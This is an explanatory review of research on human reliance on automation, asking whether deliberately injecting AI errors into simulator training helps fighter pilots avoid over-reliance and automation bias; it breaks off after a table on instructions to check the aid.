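# Training fighter pilots to rely on AI assistants correctly by showing them AI failures in simulation

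## What it means to rely on an AI assistant correctly

Fighter pilots are starting to fly with AI assistants, software that classifies targets, recommends tactics or flies uncrewed aircraft for the pilot. These assistants are usually right but sometimes wrong, and the pilot often has only seconds to tell which. One proposed way to prepare pilots is failure injection, in which an instructor makes the simulated AI err at chosen moments so that pilots first encounter its mistakes in training rather than in combat. The idea grew out of research on older automation, such as autopilots and alarm systems. Most of the direct evidence comes from students running process-control simulations. Only a few experiments have used fighter pilots, and those test how pilots react to AI errors, not whether practice with errors helps them later.

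*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) provides a good example of the problem, set in an F-16 simulator. The pilot's mission is to suppress enemy air defences, which here means finding and destroying enemy radars. The pilot directs four uncrewed aircraft, which the US Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). These aircraft detect radar emitters, some of which are decoys. Software combines the sensor readings from all four aircraft into one confidence score per emitter and displays it on a tablet in the cockpit. Under the rules of the exercise, a score above 80% counts as a recommendation to attack.

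Suppose the assistant labels an emitter "target, 85% confidence". The pilot can accept the label and attack, open the separate readings from each aircraft to see whether they support the combined score, or reject the label and treat the emitter as a decoy. The pilot can't decide from the score alone, because the experimenters controlled whether each emitter's score was accurate, and a decoy could have a high score. French researchers expect much the same situation in Europe's next fighters. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality flight in which aircrew had at most ten seconds to judge each target proposal while flying low over terrain.

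### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is whether the person then follows the label, checks it or overrides it. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the person's intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. A pilot who trusts the 85% label may check it anyway because there is time. Another pilot may doubt the label but attack anyway because a missile site is about to come into range and the pilot has no attention to spare for four pages of sensor data.

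Scielzo and Lin measured trust separately from how often participants complied with the recommendations they were given. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale on a tablet, which blinked if they went 45 seconds without entering a rating. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the AI appropriately. People can, for instance, rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them. A drop in pilots' trust scores after a training course is therefore not enough to show that the course changed how they use the AI.

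Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They also describe trust by its resolution, which is how precisely it separates more capable automation from less capable automation, and its specificity, which is whether it applies to a particular function or moment or to the system as a whole. A pilot might correctly believe that the emitter labels are right nine times in ten but have no idea which conditions make them wrong. That pilot's trust is well calibrated on average, but it doesn't help the pilot decide whether to believe the label on the screen.

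### Wrong labels and missing ones

A pilot who attacks a decoy because the tablet showed 85% makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. If the four aircraft fail to report a real radar and the pilot never looks for one because the tablet shows nothing, the pilot makes an omission error. One assistant can cause both. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) studied an aid for a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. Trusting the alarm too much led operators to miss faults, and trusting the diagnosis too much led them to make the wrong repair.

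Researchers on alarms distinguish between two responses. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance is doing nothing while the system gives no alert. Because "reliance" in the broad sense covers both, "relying on silence" is a clearer name for the second. Each response should depend on a different property of the system. Suppose the aircraft survey 100 sites, of which 20 hold a real radar. They correctly flag 18 of the real radars and wrongly flag 2 of the other sites.

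- Of the 20 flagged sites, 18 are real, so an alert is right 90% of the time. That figure should govern compliance.
- Of the 80 sites without a flag, 78 are clear, so silence is right 97.5% of the time. That figure should govern relying on silence.

Both figures depend on how many sites hold a radar, as well as on the sensors. If the same aircraft flies in an area where only 5 sites in 100 hold a radar, and its sensors keep the same detection and false-alarm rates, an alert is right only about 65% of the time. The pilot should check more alerts there, even though the AI has not changed.

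Bahner and colleagues noted that researchers still disagreed about whether people keep the two responses apart. In their own experiment, though, students who had experienced missed alarms in training became more watchful in quiet periods but no better at catching false diagnoses.

Two more terms describe how a person gets into these errors. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. A pilot who has stopped opening the sensor pages may be complacent long before a wrong label appears, and the complacency may never cause harm. Automation bias is using the recommendation as a substitute for seeking and weighing the evidence. The two usually occur together, but a pilot might open all four sets of readings, find that two of them point to a decoy, and still attack because the tablet shows 85%. Something like this happened in Bahner and colleagues' experiment.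 Most of the 23 students followed a false diagnosis, and about a fifth of those who did, only three or four people, had first called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. This suggests that teaching pilots to check more often will not be enough if some of them check and then defer to the recommendation anyway.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared in both experts and beginners when other tasks competed with watching the automation. Fighter pilots nearly always have other tasks. Scielzo and Lin deliberately added one in some missions, where fishing boats that had been neutral turned hostile and the pilot had to steer around them while still sorting radars from decoys.

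### Two ways to be wrong

Lee and See describe real cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A pilot with calibrated reliance avoids both mistakes by following the AI when it is likely to be right and checking or overriding it when it is likely to be wrong.

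An instructor can measure a pilot's reliance on the AI with two rates. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the pilot follows, and under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that the pilot rejects. Both are zero for an ideal pilot. For example, suppose the AI gives 100 labels, 90 right and 10 wrong, and every emitter is either a target or a decoy, so rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer.

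| How the pilot behaves | Right labels followed (of 90) | Wrong labels followed (of 10) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 90 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 90 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| Follows 80% of labels, without regard to the evidence | 72 | 8 | 20% | 80% | 74 |
| Checks doubtful labels and usually judges them well | 87 | 2 | 3% | 20% | 95 |

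The pilot who follows every label and the pilot who rejects every label are equally bad at telling right labels from wrong ones, since neither is trying to. The third pilot trusts the AI less, perhaps after a bad experience, but has learned nothing about when it fails. Over-reliance falls from 100% to 80%, and under-reliance rises by the same amount. This is because a pilot who follows some fraction *f* of labels at random follows *f* of the wrong ones and rejects 1 − *f* of the right ones, so the two rates always add up to 100%. Lowering trust changes the two rates but not their sum, which falls only when the pilot gets better at telling right labels from wrong ones, as in the last row.

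Following every label yields 90 correct decisions, while blanket wariness yields 74, because the wary pilot rejected 2 wrong labels and 18 right ones. Some mistakes do more harm than others, and wasting a missile on a decoy may matter less or more than leaving a radar working. But on these figures, general wariness is better than following every label only if following one wrong label does more harm than rejecting nine right ones, and in that case the pilot would do better still to ignore the AI altogether.

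The two rates don't measure the time a pilot spends checking. A pilot could score zero on both by opening every sensor page for every emitter, and run out of time. Needless rechecking is also a form of under-reliance, even when the pilot eventually accepts the label. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) treats dividing attention between monitoring the autonomy and doing everything else as the central problem. Because checking takes attention away from other tasks, a good score has to be reported with the time the pilot took to achieve it.

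Published rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are not always comparable, because researchers calculate them differently. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten took the simple view above. Another ten recorded each person's answer before showing the advice, and counted over-reliance only when wrong advice changed a right answer to a wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, gives figures of this kind: wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped. When two AIs agreed on the same wrong answer, the first figure rose above 10%, which might matter to a pilot looking at four aircraft that all agree. These figures can't be compared with those in the table. The simple rates suit the cockpit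 better, because a pilot who sees the score as soon as the emitter appears has no first answer to record.

### Why an instructor would add errors

Trainees need to see some wrong labels to learn to tell them from right ones, but a good AI assistant produces very few. Suppose the labels are right 99% of the time and a trainee flies ten missions with five emitters each, the number Scielzo and Lin used. If errors are independent, about six in ten trainees will finish without seeing one. Whenever these trainees check a label against the sensor pages, the two will agree. They will naturally conclude that checking wastes time, which is true of the AI they have seen so far.

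Failure injection supplies the missing examples of AI failure and is not hard to set up. In Scielzo and Lin's study, experimenters set the accuracy of each score from a control station, then sent reports to the tablet telling participants whether they had classified the emitter correctly. Hurault and colleagues ran a 45-minute practice session on an ordinary computer, in which half of 160 target proposals were wrong and aircrew received feedback after each answer. These aircrew made fewer errors the next day than a comparison group that had no practice of any kind, so the result cannot show that the wrong proposals caused the improvement. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes slipping deliberate mistakes into the AI assistance people use at work to find out who relies on it too much, with training as one possible response.

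Bahner and colleagues start from the finding that even one failure can sharply reduce a person's trust. If too much trust causes complacency, experiencing failures should correct it. But as the table shows, a pilot can lose trust without getting better at spotting wrong labels. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Failure injection might still help, because practice with a faulty aid differs from simple practice with a reliable one, and training might reduce a bias that it cannot prevent. But overall, their review weighs against failure injection, so anyone proposing it needs evidence for each step of the following chain.

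1. The trainee notices the error. An injected mistake that passes unseen, with no report afterwards, looks to the trainee like one more correct label.
2. The trainee changes how they check. Feeling more suspicious is not enough. The pilot has to open the right sensor readings, at the right moments, and give them weight against the score.
3. The change lasts, through weeks of flying with an AI that is nearly always right and into situations that the instructor did not rehearse.
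4. The trainee does not swing into under-reliance, rejecting good labels or rechecking all of them until the assistant saves no time at all.

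## Why the first failure of a reliable system catches people out

People find it hardest to notice an AI's error when they have never seen it make one. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, argues that people respond especially badly to a first failure because it is totally unexpected. This poor response is called the first-failure effect. People may not notice the failure, or may notice it but not understand what the automation is doing. After long use, they may also have lost the manual skill they now need.

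An air force can know about an AI error that a pilot has never seen. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens describes failures that occur perhaps 0.1% of the time across all users but that the typical user has never experienced. If 500 pilots each handle 20 AI labels a month and 0.1% of the labels are wrong, there are about ten errors that month, and about 490 of the pilots see none.

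### How good advice weakens checking

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a feedback loop that could produce this effect. In the cockpit, each correct label on the tablet would raise the pilot's trust a little, so the pilot would open fewer sensor pages to check the next one. If that label was also correct, skipping the pages would have saved time and done no harm, which would encourage the pilot to skip more next time. Some researchers call this "learned carelessness".

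The more reliable the AI is, the longer a pilot can usually go without checking its labels before accepting a wrong one. Suppose a pilot accepts 20 labels without checking any of them. If the labels are right 99% of the time, there is an 82% chance that all 20 are right. If they are right 90% of the time, the chance is only 12%.

A mistake the pilot discovers starts a second loop, in which trust falls and checking increases. Reichenbach and colleagues expected this loop to be much stronger than the first, because even one failure can sharply reduce trust.

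Checking less isn't always careless, though. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 42 engineering students use a diagnostic aid much like the one in Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft simulation. The researchers logged which readings each student opened before accepting a diagnosis. Some were necessary to confirm it and others were merely useful. As the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, the students mostly dropped redundant checks, opening fewer of the useful readings but still opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones.

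Competing tasks also draw attention away from checking. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, how much they do so depends on the person, the situation and the automation, and changes as these interact. The same pilot might therefore check carefully on a quiet patrol and barely at all while avoiding a missile. A second crew member won't reliably prevent this, because automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

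Wickens's 2021 talk includes a simple formula for where people look:

likelihood of looking at a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much a display stands out, effort is the work of getting to it, expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is to show something new, and value is how much the information matters. The value of the sensor pages behind an emitter's score stays high because they can expose a decoy. But each correct label lowers the pilot's expectancy of finding anything there, and opening four pages takes effort. A pilot can therefore believe that the pages matter and still stop opening them.

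In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students completed slightly fewer of the necessary checks when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened.

### Wrong advice is worse than no advice

An aid that people have come to depend on can fail by giving a wrong answer or no answer. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these failures in another process-control simulation. The aid gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group nothing. A third group worked without an aid throughout.

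While the aid was correct, it made participants faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. Losing the aid and receiving wrong advice both worsened all three measures, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. Participants who lost the aid took longer and became only modestly less accurate. Both groups had seen the same run of correct advice, so different expectations of trouble can't explain the result, though they might explain the results of earlier comparisons of the two kinds of error.

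This is probably because people without advice know they still have a problem to solve, while people with wrong advice seem to have the answer already. If so, an instructor who only blanks the tablet is training pilots for the easier failure. A blank score still shows the pilot that there is an emitter to judge, but nothing prompts the pilot to look for a radar that the aircraft never detected. The milder effect of missing advice may therefore not apply to omission errors of that kind.

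Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids show lower confidence in uncertain conditions. The score on the F-16 tablet would protect a pilot this way only if it fell when the label was likely to be wrong.

Making the evidence easier to see may help more. Wickens reports experiments in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft into conflict with another. The participants resolved fewer conflicts at this first failure than when the advice was correct. The drop was much smaller for the half who had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. The display let them see the problem without working out the altitudes themselves. Air forces could use a similar display instead of failure injection or alongside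 it.

### More automation helps until it fails

The degree of automation (DOA) is how much of a task automation does, which can range from highlighting useful information to choosing an action and carrying it out. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments that varied the DOA. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

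In an experiment that Wickens describes, participants steered a simulated robotic arm towards a target. In one version of the task, the computer drew a line for them to follow, and in another an autopilot followed the line for them. They had several hours of practice and six trials with perfect automation. On the seventh trial the computer had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning that the arm was close to a hazard also failed. The autopilot, which had given the best results when the coordinates were right, gave the worst results on this trial. The line without the autopilot gave some of the benefit and did little harm when it was wrong.

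An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on in-flight icing, recounted by Manzey and colleagues, provides similar evidence from pilots. One aid told pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, and often followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The aid that recommended an action did more harm when wrong. By the same logic, an error by an AI that flies an uncrewed aircraft and picks its targets could be harder to recover from than an error by one that only labels emitters.

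Researchers dispute whether the lumberjack effect applies to experts in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scope simulator. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness of the situation. Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure in this study was in a plant valve, while the automation that helped the crews with their procedures kept working. They also noted that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews' own ratings of how out of the loop they felt fit the lumberjack effect.

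The objection about the valve is good, since a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. But discounting the nuclear study as evidence against the effect doesn't show that the effect exists, and Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

A low degree of automation doesn't prevent commission errors either. Manzey and colleagues gave each of their 42 students one of three aids. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the repair steps, and the third carried out the repair once the student agreed. Each aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. Six of the 14 students with the first aid followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven of 14 with the second and five of 14 with the third. Of another 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The groups are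 too small to rank the three aids, but displaying a diagnosis was clearly enough to mislead many students.

### What one early failure changes

Most of these experiments compare a first failure with correct advice, or with no aid. To test whether being first makes a failure worse, researchers have to give the same error to people who have seen the system fail and people who have not. Reichenbach and colleagues did this with 88 engineering students, and the 2012 paper gives a fuller account.

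The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults in the life-support system by hand, and had to pass a test the next day. On the third day the experimenters introduced the aid, which displayed a diagnosis when an alarm came on and carried out the repair if the student confirmed it. To check the diagnosis, students had to click on tank levels, flow rates or graphs, which each stayed visible for only ten seconds. Meanwhile they had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and respond to an icon that appeared about twice a minute. After a wrong repair the alarm stayed on, and the student had to control the affected system manually until the right repair was complete.

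The experimenters told every student that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to always cross-check it. They also told them to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would really end. Two of the four groups of 22 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave each group either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

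| Wrong diagnosis at the start | Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |

In total, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure made the commission error, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. This is the most direct evidence here for the first-failure effect, and it suggests that seeing a single early failure can greatly reduce the effect. But the counts are very small, and the difference would no longer have been statistically significant if one more student in the early-failure groups had made the error. The true benefit could be much smaller than the observed difference.

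The early failure also made students check more thoroughly. In the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, against 92.0% for those who had not. They did not take significantly longer to decide. Their trust in the aid slowly returned as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they went on checking just as thoroughly. Instructors would hope for this result, since a pilot who trusts a good AI and still checks it loses little of its benefit.

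All 88 students had heard the warning to cross-check, so the warning can't explain the difference between the groups. Wickens proposes letting people experience a first failure during training, as an inoculation, because he argues that people learn more robustly from experience than from description. The result fits this view. But the early failure came at the start of the same session as the final one, at most about two hours earlier, and involved the same aid. An instructor would put the early failure in a separate training phase and need its effect to last much longer. Manzey and colleagues caution that habits with automation usually develop over months and years, a process they had to compress into a few hours.

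### Twenty correct diagnoses did no more harm than five

Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made no more errors than students who had seen 5, which doesn't fit the idea that carelessness simply builds up with each correct diagnosis. Among those with no earlier failure, 13.6% (three students) followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, and 27.3% (six students) did so after 5. These numbers are too small to show that longer experience protects people. Across all four groups, the totals were almost equal, with five errors after 20 correct diagnoses and six after 5.

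The loop also requires people to check less as their trust rises, but the data do not show this within a two-hour session. Among the students who had not seen a failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, as the loop requires, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly during the session.

The students may have relaxed before the main session began, since the aid had always been right in their short practice. Or longer practice may have made them better at reading the data, which offset any growing carelessness. The loop may also take weeks to have a visible effect, or be too weak to detect in groups of 22.

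If the students had relaxed early, pilots could become vulnerable to a first failure after only a few correct labels, and an instructor would not need a long run of them before injecting an error. The experiment doesn't show how much more vulnerable people become after a year of reliable service, or whether the benefit of an early failure fades. Only two students who had seen an early failure still followed the final wrong diagnosis. Both were in the group that saw 20 correct diagnoses in between, but two people are far too few to establish a trend.

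### Looking but not seeing

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed to see the mistake, but five had. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five could not report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was actually much lower. The fourth could not recall how two crucial readings compared. Only the fifth knew that the data contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only 4 could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

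Reichenbach and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The students carried out the checks but didn't take in what was on the screen. Only one student appears instead to have taken in the contrary evidence and given it too little weight.

Manzey and colleagues' experiment with the three aids also supports this. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was correct, but those who missed it did not.

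Neither result fully proves the point. The students who slowed down may have done so because they had already noticed the conflict, rather than noticing it because they slowed down. The recall test can't fully separate failing to see a number from forgetting it, or from remembering it wrongly after accepting the aid's diagnosis. Four students are also very few. But the two experiments agree despite using different measures, and Manzey and colleagues cite a similar finding in pilots. In a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), pilots looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

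A fighter pilot could likewise open all four sensor pages before every attack and still see only what the 85% score had led them to expect. Practice would have to teach the pilot to form a judgement from the readings and compare it with the label. An instructor would also need to ask the pilot what the readings showed, as the experimenters did, because all five of those students would have received full marks if judged only on which pages they opened.

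## What happens when trainees meet a faulty aid in training

In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, the early failure that helped the students came in the same session as the test. An instructor who uses failure injection needs to know whether errors met in a separate training phase protect people later, on the job. A few small experiments address this, most of them from one laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Practice with failures did help in these experiments, but mainly against the kind of failure people had practised.

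### Practising with faults the aid missed

Bahner and colleagues used the simulated life-support system, in which five subsystems keep a spacecraft's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within limits. The system normally runs by itself, but when a valve leaks or blocks, or a sensor breaks, the operator has to find the fault and order the right repair. This version of the aid also lists the repair steps, which the operator carries out by hand. The aid can fail by missing a fault, so no alarm comes on, or by naming the wrong one.

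The researchers recruited 24 engineering students, who spent four hours learning to find and manage faults without the aid. On another day, the students practised with the aid for an hour and met ten faults. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid handled all ten faults correctly for half the students, but for the other half it missed two and correctly diagnosed the other eight. To make sure the second group noticed the misses, the researchers had them record every fault and gave them feedback on their records after each 20-minute unit, so any benefit comes from the failures and the feedback together.

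The test followed in the same session, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Students made an omission error if the aid missed a fault and they did not acknowledge it before a reading had gone far outside its normal range. The researchers dropped one student who had not followed the procedure, leaving 23.

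| Error by the aid during the test | Practised with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault: students who overlooked it | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Second missed fault: students who overlooked it | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) |
| Wrong diagnosis: students who followed it | About the same in both groups: 17 of 23 overall (74%) | |

Bahner and colleagues report only percentages, so the table gives the counts that match them. These counts seem to leave out two or three of the 12 warned students at each missed fault.

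The difference at the first missed fault is large. It would still have been statistically significant if one more of the trained students had overlooked the fault, but not if two more had. With so few people, its true size is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20 to 80 percentage points, so the practice could have been moderately or extremely useful.

The trained students also watched the system more closely while the aid was silent. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they opened an average of 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for the students who had only heard the warning. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it showed no sign of shrinking over the nine faults.

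Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between the students who caught the first fault the aid missed and those who overlooked it. This result does not support the explanation that trained students caught the fault because they looked at more readings, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a link. Alternatively, practice may have taught students what an unreported fault looks like, such as which reading starts to drift and how fast. If so, an instructor who counted how often pilots opened their sensor pages would miss part of what the pilots had learned.

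### Practice with one failure did not protect against another

Practising with missed faults did not help students when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis of the fourteenth fault. Most students accepted the diagnosis, and those who did were split almost equally between the trained and warned groups. By then, the warned students had seen the aid miss two faults during the test, and the trained students had seen it miss four in all.

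Every student had seen the aid fail by that point, so the error rates are weak evidence of the training's effect. The students' checking during the first nine faults is better evidence, because the aid had not yet made any mistakes in the test. The trained students checked no more thoroughly than the others, and both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

The six students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked earlier diagnoses more thoroughly, opening 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for the 17 who followed it. But how closely students watched the system in quiet periods was unrelated to whether they caught the wrong diagnosis, and students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other. Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent. Their sample is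 too small to rule out a weak connection, but the two kinds of error were clearly not strongly linked.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory (Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, 2006), in which students met wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed faults. These students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail, but they did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent. The researchers found this second result while exploring the data, and they ran the experiment with missed faults partly to test whether the pattern would hold when they predicted it in advance, which it did.

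Practice with wrong diagnoses increased checking but did not remove the risk of following one. Manzey and colleagues report that in a 24-person experiment on this kind of training, five participants (21%) still followed a wrong diagnosis. That is too few to show whether the training prevented any errors. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five participants had been in the same group. The evidence for this kind of practice is therefore mostly that people checked more. The best evidence that it also reduces errors is still the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues.

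### Why the protection is so specific

The students' behaviour makes sense given what they had seen. In training, the aid missed two of ten faults, but all eight of the diagnoses it gave were right. A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates how likely something is to work next time for a person who started with no opinion about it:

estimated chance of success = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

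| What the student is judging | After practice with two missed faults | After practice with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Will the aid detect the next fault? | 9/12 = 75% | 11/12 = 92% |
| Will its next diagnosis be right? | 9/10 = 90% | 11/12 = 92% |

This calculation, which the students presumably did not do themselves, shows that the practice gave them a good reason to doubt the aid's silence but almost no new reason to doubt its diagnoses. The wrong diagnosis at the end of the test was the first that either group had seen. Before it, the trained students had seen 19 diagnoses from the aid and the warned students had seen 21, all of them correct.

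Bahner and colleagues regard this as a good sign, because it is the specific kind of trust that Lee and See describe. A pilot who has learned that the aircraft often overlook radars but rarely mislabel them should be warier of missed radars than of wrong labels. However, Bahner and colleagues note that Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

Specific trust becomes dangerous when the AI's errors in service differ from those in training, as another process-control experiment suggests. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with one of three automatic repair systems. One was fully reliable, one detected faults but could misdiagnose them, and one could miss faults. A week later, all the participants worked for three hours and met both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. Those who had trained with the system that could miss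 faults showed very high automation bias when the diagnosis was wrong. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did.

The first of those results could mean that practice with missed faults did not protect people against wrong diagnoses, as in Berlin, or that it made them worse at dealing with them. If an aid's only visible weakness is that it sometimes misses faults, people may learn to assume that everything it does report is true. Training that creates a harmful expectation like this is called negative training. Similarly, a pilot who had practised only with radars that the aircraft failed to report might trust the aircraft too much when it does report one.

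Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an automated system and the ways each can fail. This is manageable for an aid with two functions, but it would be much harder for an AI assistant that detects emitters, classifies them, recommends tactics and flies several aircraft.

It is also unclear how narrow the protection is within a single function. A pilot who has practised with decoys that the AI labelled as radars may or may not be better prepared for radars that it labels as decoys. The two errors look different on the tablet, and only the first would lead the pilot to waste a weapon.

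### One real failure teaches much the same lesson

Of the students who had only heard a warning, eight of ten overlooked the first fault the aid missed, but only two of nine overlooked the second, even though they had no further training. The second fault does not seem to have been easier to spot, because the trained students did equally well on both. The warned students probably learned from the first fault what the others had already learned in practice.

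Two failures in training therefore left students about as alert as one failure on the job did. The training's benefit was that more students were ready for the first fault the aid missed. Overlooking that fault had only minor consequences in the simulated spacecraft, but the first radar that the AI fails to report to a pilot may be the one that guides a missile to the aircraft.

Pilots can't count on routine flying to teach them about AI failures, because a good AI rarely fails. The problem is worse because experiencing one kind of error protects pilots only against that kind, so they would have to encounter each kind separately.

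Trainees can also learn from a real failure only if they find out about it. An undetected fault in the life-support system pushed the readings further and further from normal, so a student who had overlooked it would probably notice eventually. A pilot who attacks a decoy, however, may never learn that it was one.

### Telling people to check

Instructions are much cheaper than simulator time, so it matters whether they work as well. *Automation*, Skitka's report on NASA-funded research, describes experiments in which students did a simplified version of an airline pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed waypoints on a map or when gauges went into the red. A monitoring aid announced these events and told them what to do.

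The experimenters told the students that the aid sometimes failed but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Everything was on one screen, so the students could check an instruction at a glance, whereas the Berlin students had to click on each reading.

One experiment compared students who did a task with the aid to students who did the same task without it. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

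These students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events and 94% of its instructions were right, but when asked afterwards, the students put both figures at about 82%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, which is a serious problem for any training that works only by lowering trust.

A trainee's sense of responsibility may matter more. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors, as did students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate. The correlations were about 0.4 for omission errors and between 0.6 and 0.7 for commission errors. Correlations from 39 people cannot show that these beliefs caused the errors, but they suggest that an instructor should make it clear that the pilot is still responsible for judging each target.

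The students also met 12 errors in one session without learning to catch them reliably, whereas one missed fault seems to have been enough in Berlin. The task design may explain some of this, because a gauge that a student failed to reset returned to a safe value after ten seconds, leaving no trace of the mistake. The two tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this explanation, but it fits the idea that people have to discover an error before they can learn from it.

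### A briefing on automation bias worked better than an order

Skitka then tested several ways to prevent these errors. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot, and the other helped watch the displays while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

The experimenters told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and told a second group that they must. They told a third group to check every instruction and also briefed them on automation bias. The briefing explained that people tend to rely too much on decision aids, described omission and commission errors, and told students how to avoid these errors. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction from the aid.

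| What the experimenters told the students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 | 55% |
| How automation bias leads to errors, and that they must check | 2.59 | 43% |

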